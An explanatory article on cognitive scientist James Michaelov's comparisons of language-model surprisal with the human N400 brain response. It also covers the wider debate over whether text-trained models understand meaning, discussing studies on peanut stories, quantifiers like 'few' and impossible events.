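# James Michaelov on whether language models understand language

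## The dispute over understanding and what Michaelov has said about it

A language model is a computer system trained to estimate the probability of each possible next word given the words before it. Such models underlie chatbots like ChatGPT, and linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether they understand language or only produce fluent text. James Michaelov's work is related to this dispute but mostly not part of it. He is a cognitive scientist who compares the predictions of language models with people's brain responses and judgements. He received his doctorate from the University of California San Diego in 2024 and then became a postdoctoral researcher at MIT.

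*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "meaning".

### Form without meaning

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding is recovering i from e. They argue that a model trained only on text receives expressions but no intents, so it has nothing from which to learn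 the pairing, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands, A and B, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and in time learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similarly worded messages. The reply succeeds because A reads the meaning into it herself. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected any of these words with an object.

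Bender and Koller make the same point with a programming language. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs, outputs or a compiler, and then asking it to run a program. They admit that this would be unfair, because the code alone does not record what the code does, which is the point of the example. Colleagues objected that GitHub also holds unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some meaning from those tests, provided that its developer had equipped it to recognise them, but they count this as partial grounding (a link from language to something outside it).

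Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained solely to predict strings of text. They exempt models that also learn from data in which people have marked how one text relates to another. Most current chatbots have had some further training, but Michaelov mostly experiments on models trained only for prediction, which the argument does cover. Bender and Koller hold that such models learn "some reflection of meaning", such as which words resemble each other.

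Bender and Koller's position rests on a definition of meaning, so a model's performance can hardly refute it. They say that if a model trained on unpaired texts in two languages came to translate as well as a system trained on real translations, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. They do make one prediction about performance. Because people keep having new things to say, the octopus would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, and its language would eventually diverge from that of someone who understood. This part of the argument looks weak now that models routinely give usable answers to new requests, but that weakness does not affect the definition of meaning.

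### Meaning as a web of relations

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. They object that it assumes, without showing, that reference (the tie between a word and a thing) is the key to meaning. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" could not have one. Concrete words pose a similar problem. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, or be larger than a house, or be a pheromone used by intelligent ants, and people know the word without having considered all of these possibilities. Piantadosi and Hill argue that the concept is defined by its role. A stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards changed what "payment" could be, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Philosophers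 call this view conceptual role theory.

On this account, text can teach conceptual roles because people's concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes them. They also draw on a result from the mathematics of dynamical systems, that one can sometimes rebuild the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a one-dimensional record of its state over time. Text might be a similarly limited record of human thought. The analogy shows only that recovering conceptual roles from text is possible. They say that whether prediction training does so is an empirical question, and they judge the evidence so far a "promising, partial affirmative". That evidence includes a finding by Abdou and colleagues that a model trained on text reproduced key parts of the geometry of colour, that is, which colours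 lie close to which.

The word "water" meant something to people before they knew that water is H2O, so "coconut" may mean something to the octopus even though it does not know what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill grant that reference matters for some concepts, and that experience of acting in the world may lead to the richest understanding. They claim only that a text-trained model has part of the understanding that people have.

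The size of that part depends on how demanding a conceptual role is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to inference and to the way concepts combine. Linking stamps with letters does not show that a system can work out what happens to a letter without a stamp. Experiments can help here. Bender and Koller's definition answers the question from the training data alone, before any experiment, whereas Piantadosi and Hill want people to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other. Michaelov measures predictions, which give indirect evidence about those states.

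### Understanding as a model of the situation

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, distinguish shallow from deep understanding. A shallow understander recognises the words, works out how they fit together and forms a representation of the sentence that is defined only by other pieces of language and how people use them. Deep understanding goes further and includes building a situation model, a mental representation of the people, things and events that a text describes. In one of their examples, a man transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another. A reader with a situation model may wonder whether he scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together.

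The brain regions that specialise in language respond about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence, and severe damage to them can leave a person's conceptual thinking intact. Casto and colleagues therefore propose that deep understanding requires the language system to export information to other regions, which model minds, objects and places. The evidence is clearest for minds, because the right temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, responds when people read about what a character believes. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for most other regions is still thin.

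Casto and colleagues give GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as one of the clearest examples of a system with only shallow understanding. They draw on *Dissociating language and thought* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes formal competence, the knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. Early models had much formal competence but struggled with functional competence. Casto and colleagues do not extend their verdict to later models. Some text-only models develop internal specialisations rather like the brain's, and Casto and colleagues list as an open problem whether a machine needs extra non-linguistic parts for deep understanding. There is also no agreed behavioural test of depth, so the standard is hard to apply to humans or machines.

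### Surprisal, the N400 and cloze probability

Michaelov's method needs a number for how expected a word is. For a model, that number is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word in its context. In Michaelov (2024), in *Understanding the role of statistics in the predictive processing of language*, his dissertation, the formula appears as follows (here with the logarithm to base 2, which gives an answer in bits):

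S(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Halving the probability adds one bit. The logarithm therefore spreads out the unlikely words, whose raw probabilities are all close to zero.

In people, the corresponding measure is the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is less expected. Many researchers take it as evidence that people predict upcoming words. In one experiment, DeLong and colleagues gave readers a sentence about a boy who went outside on a breezy day to fly something, and the N400 was larger for "an" than for "a". The two articles mean the same thing, so the difference suggests that readers already expected "kite". Attempts to replicate the effect had mixed results, but a 2020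 meta-analysis judged it small and reliable.

The N400 does not reflect every part of comprehension. "Every morning at breakfast the eggs would eat" is absurd, yet "eat" produces no larger an N400 there than after "the boys". On the account that Michaelov builds on, breakfast makes eating expected, and the brain registers who is eating what in a later response. A model that matches the N400 has therefore matched people's expectations about words, which is much less than having a situation model.

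Before language models were good enough for the job, researchers estimated how expected a word was by asking people. Cloze probability is the share of people who fill a gap in a sentence with a given word. Each volunteer gives only a first choice, so with thirty volunteers no word can score between zero and 1 in 30. The volunteers can also draw on anything they know, from books or from life, and researchers can't tell which they used.

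### What Michaelov asks, and what he deflates

That last limit explains why Michaelov turned to models. In his dissertation, he studies how far language statistics, the patterns of which words occur with which others in text, can explain the predictions people make while understanding language. A language model has learned only from text, so he knows where its predictions come from. If they track the N400, text statistics could in principle account for what the brain is doing. He says outright that a close correlation does not prove that statistics drive human prediction. The idea has some independent support from studies of people blind from birth, who judge the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, so people can evidently learn a good deal about the visible world from talk.

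Michaelov has described this use of models in two talks with nearly the same abstract. In *What can language models tell us about the N400?*, a talk at Saarland University, he presented language models as a "deflationary tool" for studying human language processing and as a way to support positive claims about people's use of language statistics. He also used the phrase "deflationary tool" in the abstract of a February 2025 talk at MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

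Michaelov's deflationary argument is about claims made for humans, whereas a deflationary view in arguments about AI usually means that models produce fluent text without understanding it. Suppose that the N400 to a word changes with the story around it, and that researchers explain this by saying readers consult a mental representation of the story. If a model trained only on text shows the same change, the effect by itself no longer proves the explanation. His study of a peanut in love follows this reasoning. Someone could accept the argument whether they think highly or poorly of language models.

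The argument does assume, though, that models lack the machinery in question. Michaelov says he knows for certain that the predictions come from text. He does not say that they are simple, and he notes that modern models can learn complex properties of words and sentences. The safe conclusion is that an effect does not require experience beyond text. It is harder to say whether it requires something like a situation model, because nobody knows if text-trained models build one. Michaelov says a related question, whether they learn the structure of events, is still under debate.

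According to the MIT abstract, models and the N400 agree so closely that decades of experiments on people can also show researchers where to look for unexpected behaviour in models. Michaelov has done this and found systematic errors in the models.

He has also described the models themselves in fairly deflating terms. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different stages of training. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words just before it, and how similar it is in meaning to its context. This correlation leaves open how the models arrive at their predictions, and understanding could also show up in the small share of variance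 left unexplained. As training went on, the predictions moved away from the statistics of very short sequences, most of all in the larger models, which Michaelov and colleagues suggest may be learning more complex relations between words.

### No yes or no

Michaelov does not appear to have said in public whether language models understand language. Bender has, and the notes to her interview on the podcast Brain Inspired give her answer as "no". Michaelov came closest in an interview he gave as a graduate student for *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Discussing a test on which larger models repeated popular falsehoods more often, he said that it shows how models "are just repeating things they've been exposed to". He was talking about misinformation, though the remark sounds like what the sceptics say about understanding. Later in the article he says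 that what models learn doesn't "necessarily align with the kinds of tasks that people expect", so he grants that they learn something.

His dissertation also includes statements that support each side. One chapter, first published with Seana Coulson and Benjamin Bergen, states that models "do not explicitly learn meanings of words", but that they can learn semantic relationships between words. In the conclusions, Michaelov refers freely to the models' "semantic knowledge", a phrase Bender and Koller would want defined, and suggests that their knowledge of word meanings may be poorer than people's because it comes from text alone. These statements don't settle whether he thinks models understand language, so readers have to infer his position from his results, most of which he gathered to answer a question about people.

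## What the match with human brain responses shows: the peanut-in-love study

Most of Michaelov's results come from comparing surprisal with the N400. The two match closely, but whether this means that models and people do the same thing when they process a sentence depends on how much a system needs to produce the match. A system seems to need very little to reproduce one well-known effect, in which a story makes it more expected for a peanut to be in love than to be salty.

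### How close the match is

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet so Far*, compared surprisal with cloze probability as predictors of the N400. They reused brain recordings from 334 people who had read sentences one word at a time at nine British laboratories. To try to give cloze the advantage, they used sentences from an experiment about cloze probability and left out every word that no volunteer had suggested, because cloze cannot distinguish between such words. This left 94 sentences and 15,551 recorded responses.

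They scored each measure with Akaike's information criterion, which rates how well a statistical model fits the data and penalises it for each added variable. Lower is better, and a gap of 4 or more counts as considerable. GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored 11.4 points better than cloze. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two models trained to fill gaps in text, scored 8.4 and 6.5 points better. BERT, an earlier model of the same kind, scored only 1.4 points better. Michaelov and colleagues therefore claim a better fit for three models, though Michaelov counts four out of eight in his dissertation. The other four, including GPT-2, fitted worse than cloze.

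GPT-3's probabilities track the N400 more closely than cloze scores do. This doesn't mean that GPT-3 predicts words better than people do, because the N400 arises within half a second, whereas the volunteers behind a cloze score had time to think. Michaelov and colleagues take the closer match as a reason to think that people, too, may predict words from language statistics.

Surprisal can also account for some effects that researchers had put down to other causes. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, recorded 50 people reading 125 sentence openings with four possible endings each. One opening was "It's hard to admit when one is", and the endings were:

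- "wrong", the ending that most people expect
- "incorrect", which few people expect but which is related to "wrong"
- "lonely", which is about as unexpected as "incorrect" and unrelated to "wrong"
- "screened", which is implausible.

GPT-3's surprisal predicted the N400 better than cloze probability, people's plausibility ratings, or either of two measures of how similar the last word was to the words before it. Adding the plausibility ratings or the similarity scores to surprisal did not improve the fit.

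On average, only 2.3% of volunteers had suggested related words like "incorrect", against about 50% for words like "wrong", yet the N400 was almost equally small for both. GPT-3 gave words like "incorrect" higher probabilities than unrelated words, but the difference was too small to match the brain responses. Adding a measure of each word's similarity to the expected ending improved the fit slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Michaelov and colleagues still consider surprisal the best account of the effect, though in the dissertation Michaelov says it does not appear to explain all of it.

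He also reports that training a model on more text improves both its next-word predictions and its fit to the N400. Models that do better on tests involving world knowledge also fit the N400 better. He suggests that the better test scores and closer fit may both simply result from better next-word prediction, or that the knowledge of meaning that models pick up may produce the fit. The second explanation would matter more to the dispute over understanding, but the correlation doesn't show which is right.

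Better models match people's N400 responses more closely, but the trend does not hold for every human measure. When Michaelov looked at how long people spend reading each word, he found that the fit got worse as models improved. Similarly, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that models that behave like simple counts of short word sequences predict reading time best.

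Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection to drawing conclusions from fits of this kind. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, they argue that researchers treat the probabilities from different models as interchangeable even though the models compute them in different ways. They list a 2024 paper by Michaelov and colleagues among those that claim support for surprisal as a general account of processing difficulty. Using 3,085 sentences with cloze scores, they examined how predictions formed layer by layer in three small models. The final probabilities from two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, correlated at 0.92, but Pythia's predictions had built up gradually, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the last layer.

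Buxó-Lugo and colleagues tested this with cloze scores rather than brain recordings, and they don't dispute that surprisal correlates with human data. They argue that the correlation is weak evidence about the process behind it. If two models can agree this closely while working differently, so can a model and a person. The general match therefore doesn't support the claim that models understand as people do, or that people merely do what models do.

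### The original peanut experiment

Effects that seem to require a situation model, which Casto and colleagues count as part of deep understanding, are more informative. Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) found one in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*. They played 60 short Dutch stories to 42 students. In one, a woman sees a dancing peanut with a big smile. He is singing about a girl he has just met and is clearly crazy about her. The next sentence was either "The peanut was in love" or "The peanut was salted".

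On its own, "the peanut was salted" is a much more natural sentence than "the peanut was in love". But after the story, "salted" produced a larger N400 than "in love", so the story had made "in love" easier to process than "salted".

Nieuwland and Van Berkum wanted to know when context takes effect. Some theories held that listeners first work out what a sentence means by itself and only then relate it to the story. If so, listeners should always have trouble with "in love" at first, because peanuts are not alive. In a companion experiment, listeners heard a story in which a yacht with emotional problems visited a psychotherapist. "Yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" in the first sentence, but the difference had disappeared by the third. They concluded that context can immediately overrule what people know about peanuts and yachts, without an initial stage in which listeners interpret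 the sentence by itself.

It was only near the end of the paper, in what they called a "speculative remark", that they used situation models to explain how listeners understood the peanut story. On this account, listeners update their mental picture of the story until they treat the peanut as a person. Almost all the participants did report imagining the objects as cartoon characters, sometimes with arms, legs and a face. By the time Michaelov took up the question, many researchers accepted that situation models explained effects like this one.

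### Running the stories through models

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, considered two simpler explanations. In event-level priming, the story makes "in love" more expected because it describes someone being crazy about a girl, and being in love goes with that kind of event. In lexical priming, which is simpler still, it doesn't matter who the story says is crazy about whom. Words such as "singing", "crazy" and "cute" raise the expectation of "in love" because they tend to occur in similar contexts to it. Event-level priming may work partly through lexical priming.

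To test the first explanation they used six Dutch language models. To test lexical priming alone they used word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, about 300 of them here, computed so that words that keep similar company in text get similar lists. Michaelov and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words before the critical word and measured the cosine distance between that average, c, and the critical word's own vector, w:

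distance = 1 − (c · w) / (|c| |w|)

The distance is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as the angle between them widens. Averaging discards word order. "The woman sang to the peanut" and "the peanut sang to the woman" have the same average, so this method cannot represent who did what.

They used all 60 of the original Dutch stories. Each had two endings, and they presented each ending both with the full story and with only its last sentence, which made 240 items. The models received only the text before the critical word. Michaelov and colleagues then looked for two effects:

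- **Reduction effect:** "salted" has less of an advantage over "in love" with the story than without it. The advantage may shrink, vanish or turn into a disadvantage.
- **Reversal effect:** with the story, "in love" is more expected than "salted". For a language model this means lower surprisal, and for word vectors a smaller distance.

Only the reversal corresponds to what the listeners' brains showed, since the original experiment did not include the peanut sentences in isolation.

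All six language models showed the reduction effect. Only two, the medium and large Dutch versions of GPT-2, showed the reversal. In the other four, the story removed the preference for "salted" without producing a reliable preference for "in love", though one of them, RobBERT, showed a reversal before correction for the number of tests. All three sets of word vectors showed the reduction effect, and two of the three showed the reversal.

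Michaelov and colleagues warn against reading much into which models succeeded, because the models differed in size, training data and vocabulary. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) supports their caution. Hanna and colleagues translated the stories into English and ran them through ten models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. All ten showed the reversal. Given a story about a diamond who likes eating erasers and singing songs, they gave "foolish" a higher probability than "valuable". The large models made the right choice in over 90% of stories. The four Dutch failures were therefore probably due to those particular models and not to a limit on what models can learn from text.

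### What the result implies about people

Language statistics can be enough to produce the reversal, so the reversal alone does not prove that listeners use situation models. Michaelov and colleagues say that people may still use such models to understand stories. They conclude only that this experiment is weaker evidence for situation models than researchers had believed.

Michaelov and colleagues matched only the direction of the effect and left its size for later work. That matters most for lexical priming, which reproduces the peanut result but does poorly elsewhere. In the GPT-3 study, similarity to the preceding words predicted the N400 much less well than surprisal did. They also describe an earlier experiment with sentences such as "someone put a tin can right down the garbage aluminum". The word "tin" made the N400 to "aluminum" slightly smaller, but whether the sentence as a whole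 made sense mattered far more. If related words have so little influence within a sentence, they may not be enough to explain a full reversal in people, even though a calculation based on them can reproduce it. Event-level priming is a more plausible account of what listeners do than lexical priming.

### What the result implies about models

The reversal in the two GPT-2 models is weak evidence that they have a situation model in which the peanut is alive, even if people show the reversal because they imagine a living peanut. Two of the three sets of word vectors produced the same reversal, although an average of word vectors cannot record that the peanut is the one in love. A system can evidently pass this test without a situation model.

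The match isn't evidence against GPT-2 having a situation model either. GPT-2 might reach the same answer through a richer process than the word vectors do. Michaelov and colleagues allow for this when they write that event-level priming may "in some implicit, unspecified way approximate the effects" that others had attributed to situation models. They chose systems without *explicit* situation models, meaning that nobody had built one in, but they did not look for an implicit one.

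Their suggestion is also about effects. A system could make the same predictions as a situation model in a range of ordinary stories and still have no such model to rely on when a story took an unusual turn. Bender and Koller would say this of their octopus, which conversed well until the bear appeared. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that a good enough approximation across enough cases would amount to part of what people have. The peanut study can't settle this disagreement, because it covers only one kind of case, which word similarity can handle.

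Hanna and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by removing most of the context. They wrote 10,000 short openings such as "The chair spoke and began to", in which a single verb suggests that the chair is alive. They compared each model's predictions for the next word with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after a similar opening about a person. Adding the verb shifted the predictions towards those for a person. In Meta's OPT models, the shifted predictions were closer to those for a person than to those for an ordinary chair.

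The shift was uneven. After "The kilt commented and started to", the top prediction was "walk", which suits a living kilt, but after "The telephone sighed and began to", it was "ring", which suits an ordinary telephone. A single verb can also still prime the model's predictions. "Spoke" usually has a human subject, so it could raise the probability of other human actions without the model representing the chair as alive. Hanna and colleagues accept that they "cannot be certain" that the models understand what it is to be alive, and they suggest intervening on the models' internals to find out.

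A stronger behavioural test could include a story in which a woman eats a peanut while singing about the man she is crazy about. The words about love would still move an average of word vectors closer to "in love", but anyone following the story would expect the peanut to be salted. A model that got both this story and the original right would be tracking who is in love, at least to some extent. None of the 60 stories tests this, because in every one the object itself behaves like a person.

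### Where the match breaks down

We might learn more about what models lack from the exceptions to the match. Michaelov describes two clear ones in his dissertation. People's N400 is about the same size for "the murder had been witnessing" as for "the murder had been witnessed", but models assign higher surprisal to the first. Models also assign a lower probability to "the aunt heard that he" than to "the aunt heard that she", again with no difference in the N400.

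In both cases the model is more sensitive than the N400 to something odd in the sentence. "Witnessing" and "witnessed" mean nearly the same thing but differ in grammatical form. Michaelov proposes that the N400 mainly reflects the meanings of individual words, while models respond to form as well. The same idea would explain the mismatch on "incorrect". It shares most of its meaning with "wrong", so a brain that expects that meaning is almost equally prepared for either word, whereas a language model has to assign each word its own probability.

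Michaelov gives two possible reasons for the difference and does not choose between them. Models may have poorer representations of word meaning, or just different ones, because they have learned only from text. Or their representations may be similar enough to people's, but the models rely too heavily on linguistic form because they were trained only on text. The first explanation would give some support to the view that text alone leaves meaning out, though it would also fit Piantadosi and Hill's view that models have part of human understanding. The second would have less bearing on whether models understand, since it concerns how they use what they know.

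The evidence for the two clear exceptions is also old. It comes from two recurrent networks, an earlier design that processes text one word at a time through a limited memory. Both fitted the N400 worse than cloze did in the 2021 comparison. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov and colleagues discuss a similar case, "the hearty meal was devouring", and say it is still unclear whether newer models would show the same mismatch. Another possible explanation they raise is that the brain prepares for the stem "devour" and the ending adds too little to show up in the N400. Researchers could test this by changing how models divide words into pieces, without giving them new knowledge of the world.

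Michaelov suggests multimodal training, which means training a model on images or other sensory data as well as text. He cites a finding by Zhuang and colleagues that visual input helps models learn what words mean. This seems more promising for some mismatches than for others. Pictures might teach a model more about what related words have in common, but it is harder to see how they would make it less sensitive to the grammatical difference between "witnessing" and "witnessed". A broader reason to try multimodal training is that the N400 also responds to faces, gestures, pictures and everyday sounds, which a text-only model cannot process.

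*Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) reports that surprisal from Qwen2-Audio, a model that handles speech as well as text, predicted brain responses between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a word, when the N400 occurs. Surprisal did not predict responses between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, when a later response called the P600 occurs. The N400 match therefore extends to at least one model trained on sound, but the result does not show whether the sound improved the match.

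## Whether good predictions show a grasp of meaning

A model can match the N400 and still mishandle a sentence, because the N400 is sometimes small for words that make no sense. In one experiment, people read about a man who lost control while mountain biking and ran into a tree. The story ended "It's a good thing he was wearing his", followed by "helmet", "dirt" or "table". No volunteer had suggested "dirt" or "table" as an ending, yet "dirt" produced a smaller N400 than "table". Psychologists call this a related anomaly effect. "Dirt" is wrong for the sentence, but its connection to mountain biking seems to be enough to make the brain partly expect it.

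Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, tested whether language models show the effect too by running sentences from three such experiments through eight models. BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R fill gaps in text, while GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and XGLM predict the next word. In two of the experiments, the related word was related to the expected ending rather than to the topic. For example, in "The commuter drove to work in her brakes after breakfast", readers expect "car" instead of "brakes", and the unrelated alternative was "poetry". All eight models gave related words lower surprisal than unrelated ones in all three experiments, except that BERT, the weakest model, showed no difference on the set containing the commuter sentence.

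Many researchers had argued that the brain needs a mechanism for linking associated words, separate from the one that predicts. Michaelov and Bergen reply that prediction alone can produce the effect, since these models only predict. They add that this does not prove the brain works that way.

They call the result "a cause for both optimism and pessimism" about the models. If a model's predictions closely match people's, its representations may work somewhat like people's. But comprehension involves much more than the predictions behind the N400, and a system that only learns to predict words might never learn the rest.

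### "Few squirrels gather nuts"

The word "few" can reverse what a sentence claims without changing what it is about. "Most squirrels gather nuts" is true and "few squirrels gather nuts" is false, but both are about squirrels and nuts. In *Rarely a problem?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) used such sentences to test whether models respond to the claim or only to the topic.

They tested 22 models on 960 English sentences. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and came from five families: GPT-2, GPT-3, Meta's OPT, EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Each set of sentences started from a phrase such as "postmen carry", added a quantifier like "most" or "few", and ended with a typical word ("mail") or an atypical one ("oil"). After "few postmen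 carry", a model was right if it gave "oil" a higher probability than "mail". All 22 models did poorly, and the larger ones generally did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling.

The sentences came from brain experiments by Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas. When people had time to judge, they rated "few" sentences as more plausible with the atypical ending. "Few" shifted their N400s slightly in the same direction, but the typical ending still produced the smaller response. Michaelov and Bergen connect their result with earlier work suggesting that larger models increasingly resemble people's processing during reading rather than the judgements they reach afterwards. If so, a model's predictions could become more like the N400 while fitting the meaning of the sentence less well.

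Gupta (2023) disputes this reading in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, which reanalyses the same data. When he removed the quantifier and scored the models again, the graphs looked almost identical. Larger models also preferred "mail" to "oil" more often after "postmen carry" alone. He concludes that the original test measures a model's knowledge of what is typical, not its comprehension of "few".

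Gupta's own test keeps the last word fixed and changes the quantifier. A model that takes account of the quantifier should satisfy

S(mail | few postmen carry) > S(mail | most postmen carry)

where S is surprisal, and the inequality should flip for "oil". On this measure larger models did better, though even the largest GPT-3 was right only about 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In a second test he compared each quantifier with no quantifier at all. Larger models improved on "few" and got worse on "most".

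Gupta's objection counts against the claim that larger models understand "few" less well. It doesn't show that the models do understand "few", because his own reanalysis suggests that adding it hardly changed which word they favoured. Michaelov gave a similar explanation in the interview with Communications of the ACM (which must date from 2023 or soon after, since the article still calls Google's chatbot Bard). He thinks larger models get better at learning that squirrels and nuts go together, and that this outweighs the effect of the quantifier. He doesn't think they become less able to account for the quantifier.

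Predicting "nuts" may also not be a mistake. A language model estimates which word comes next in text, and people seldom write "few squirrels gather nails" because nobody would think that squirrels did. The sentence might also continue "few squirrels gather nuts in April", so a reader who understood "few" perfectly could still predict "nuts". People who rate plausibility judge the finished sentence, which is a different task from predicting the next word, so the failure is weaker evidence about understanding than it first appears.

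Some evidence comes from newer models, but on a different task. In an experiment covering six languages, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed 240 people and five models pictures of black squares and white circles. Each chose whether "a few", "some", "many" or "most" of the objects were squares, and then estimated the proportion. Two of the models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, had extra training in working through problems step by step, unlike GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2.

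The step-by-step models did better. o4-mini used the four expressions for increasing proportions, in the same order as most of the human groups. GPT-4o often chose "most" even when it had estimated the squares at under half. No model used the words quite as people do. People chose "most" most frequently for proportions of 91–100%, whereas the two step-by-step models chose it most frequently somewhere between 51% and 70%. Since "most" is literally true of 60%, this difference looks more like one of usage than of logic.

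Montero and colleagues suggest that learning from patterns in text works badly for words like these, which have no topic of their own. Yet o4-mini also learned from such patterns, and further training brought it closer to people. Montero and colleagues tested "a few" (a small number) but not "few" (not many), so their results don't show whether newer models still fail on Michaelov and Bergen's sentences.

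### Impossible and improbable events

The next study avoids some of the trouble with "few", because it compares events that could happen with events that could not. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, asked which of two sentences a model gives the higher probability. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

- "doctor", which is typical
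- "patient", which is unusual but possible, and related to the topic
- "guest", which is unusual but possible, and unrelated
- "medication", which is impossible but related
- "stamp", which is impossible and unrelated.

A model gets a pair right when it assigns a higher probability to the possible ending. The table shows the percentage of English pairs that each of three models got right. Each row is labeled with an example of that kind of pair.

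| Possible ending vs impossible ending | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor vs stamp | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| doctor vs medication | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| patient vs stamp | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| guest vs stamp | 79 | 75 | 79 |
| patient vs medication | 76 | 73 | 76 |
| guest vs medication | 31 | 17 | 31 |

In the last row the models do much worse than the 50% that guessing would give, so a lack of information about which event is possible can't fully explain their errors. Michaelov and colleagues identify the other cause as relatedness to the context, which can lead a model to rate a parking ticket given "by the brake" as more likely than one given "by the explorer".

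In the "guest vs stamp" and "patient vs medication" rows, the two endings are either both unrelated or both related, so relatedness gives little help. The models still choose the possible event about three times in four. Part of this may come from word frequency, which also affected the scores. But the models seem to be somewhat sensitive to what is possible, and relatedness overrides this sensitivity when the two conflict.

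All the base models tested, from ten families including Qwen, OLMo and BLOOM, scored at or below chance on the hardest comparison, in both English and Mandarin. Larger models did no better. The Pythia models, which EleutherAI released with snapshots from throughout their training, generally improved on the other comparisons as training went on but never rose above chance on this one. Gemma 2 9B scored 17%, lower than the older Gemma 7B, which scored 41%.

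The researchers added a full stop to keep "the brake" from being read as the start of "the brake inspector". The sentence might also be read figuratively, but people had rated the English sentences of this kind as less plausible than the possible ones. A more serious limitation is that every impossible sentence gives an inanimate thing a role that only a living thing can fill. Models might do better or worse with other sentences, such as one about a pillow filled with water.

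The probability of a sentence also reflects many things besides whether it could be true. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that surprisal was higher for sentences that were odd in context than for ungrammatical ones. It lists word frequency, idiom and ambiguity among the other influences on surprisal. A model might therefore represent the difference between possible and impossible events even if its probabilities don't show it clearly.

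Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such a representation inside the models. They used pairs of sentences about events of different kinds, such as chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with fire. For each sentence they recorded the model's internal activity at the final full stop, which is a long list of numbers r. They subtracted one list from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs:

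v = average of (r₁ − r₂)

The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space that points from one kind of event to the other. They classified each new pair of sentences by checking which sentence had the larger r · v.

They then tried this on sentences from the same source as Michaelov's, including "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence with "traveler" in place of "microscope". Probabilities systematically ranked the sentences in the wrong order. The internal directions reliably separated the sentences in models with at least two billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B, which had one of the lowest scores in Michaelov's test.

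The directions also predicted people's judgements. About 5% of people said someone could clean a cloud. The estimate from Gemma 2 9B's internal directions was 9%, while the estimate from its probabilities was 57%.

Researchers can sometimes find information inside a model that the model doesn't use. To test whether this was true of the directions, Lepori and colleagues added them to two models' internal activity during text generation. After "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma 2 2B normally continued with words such as "spoon". When the researchers pushed its activity towards the impossible, it produced "song" and "video game". They call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that the directions can affect what a model writes.

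Michaelov's result therefore holds for predictions, which is all he claims in his title. It supports less strongly his broader conclusion that models' understanding of events is "far from robust", because at least some of the same models represent the distinction better than they use it in their predictions. This gap matters especially if meaning depends on how internal states relate to one another, as Piantadosi and Hill hold.

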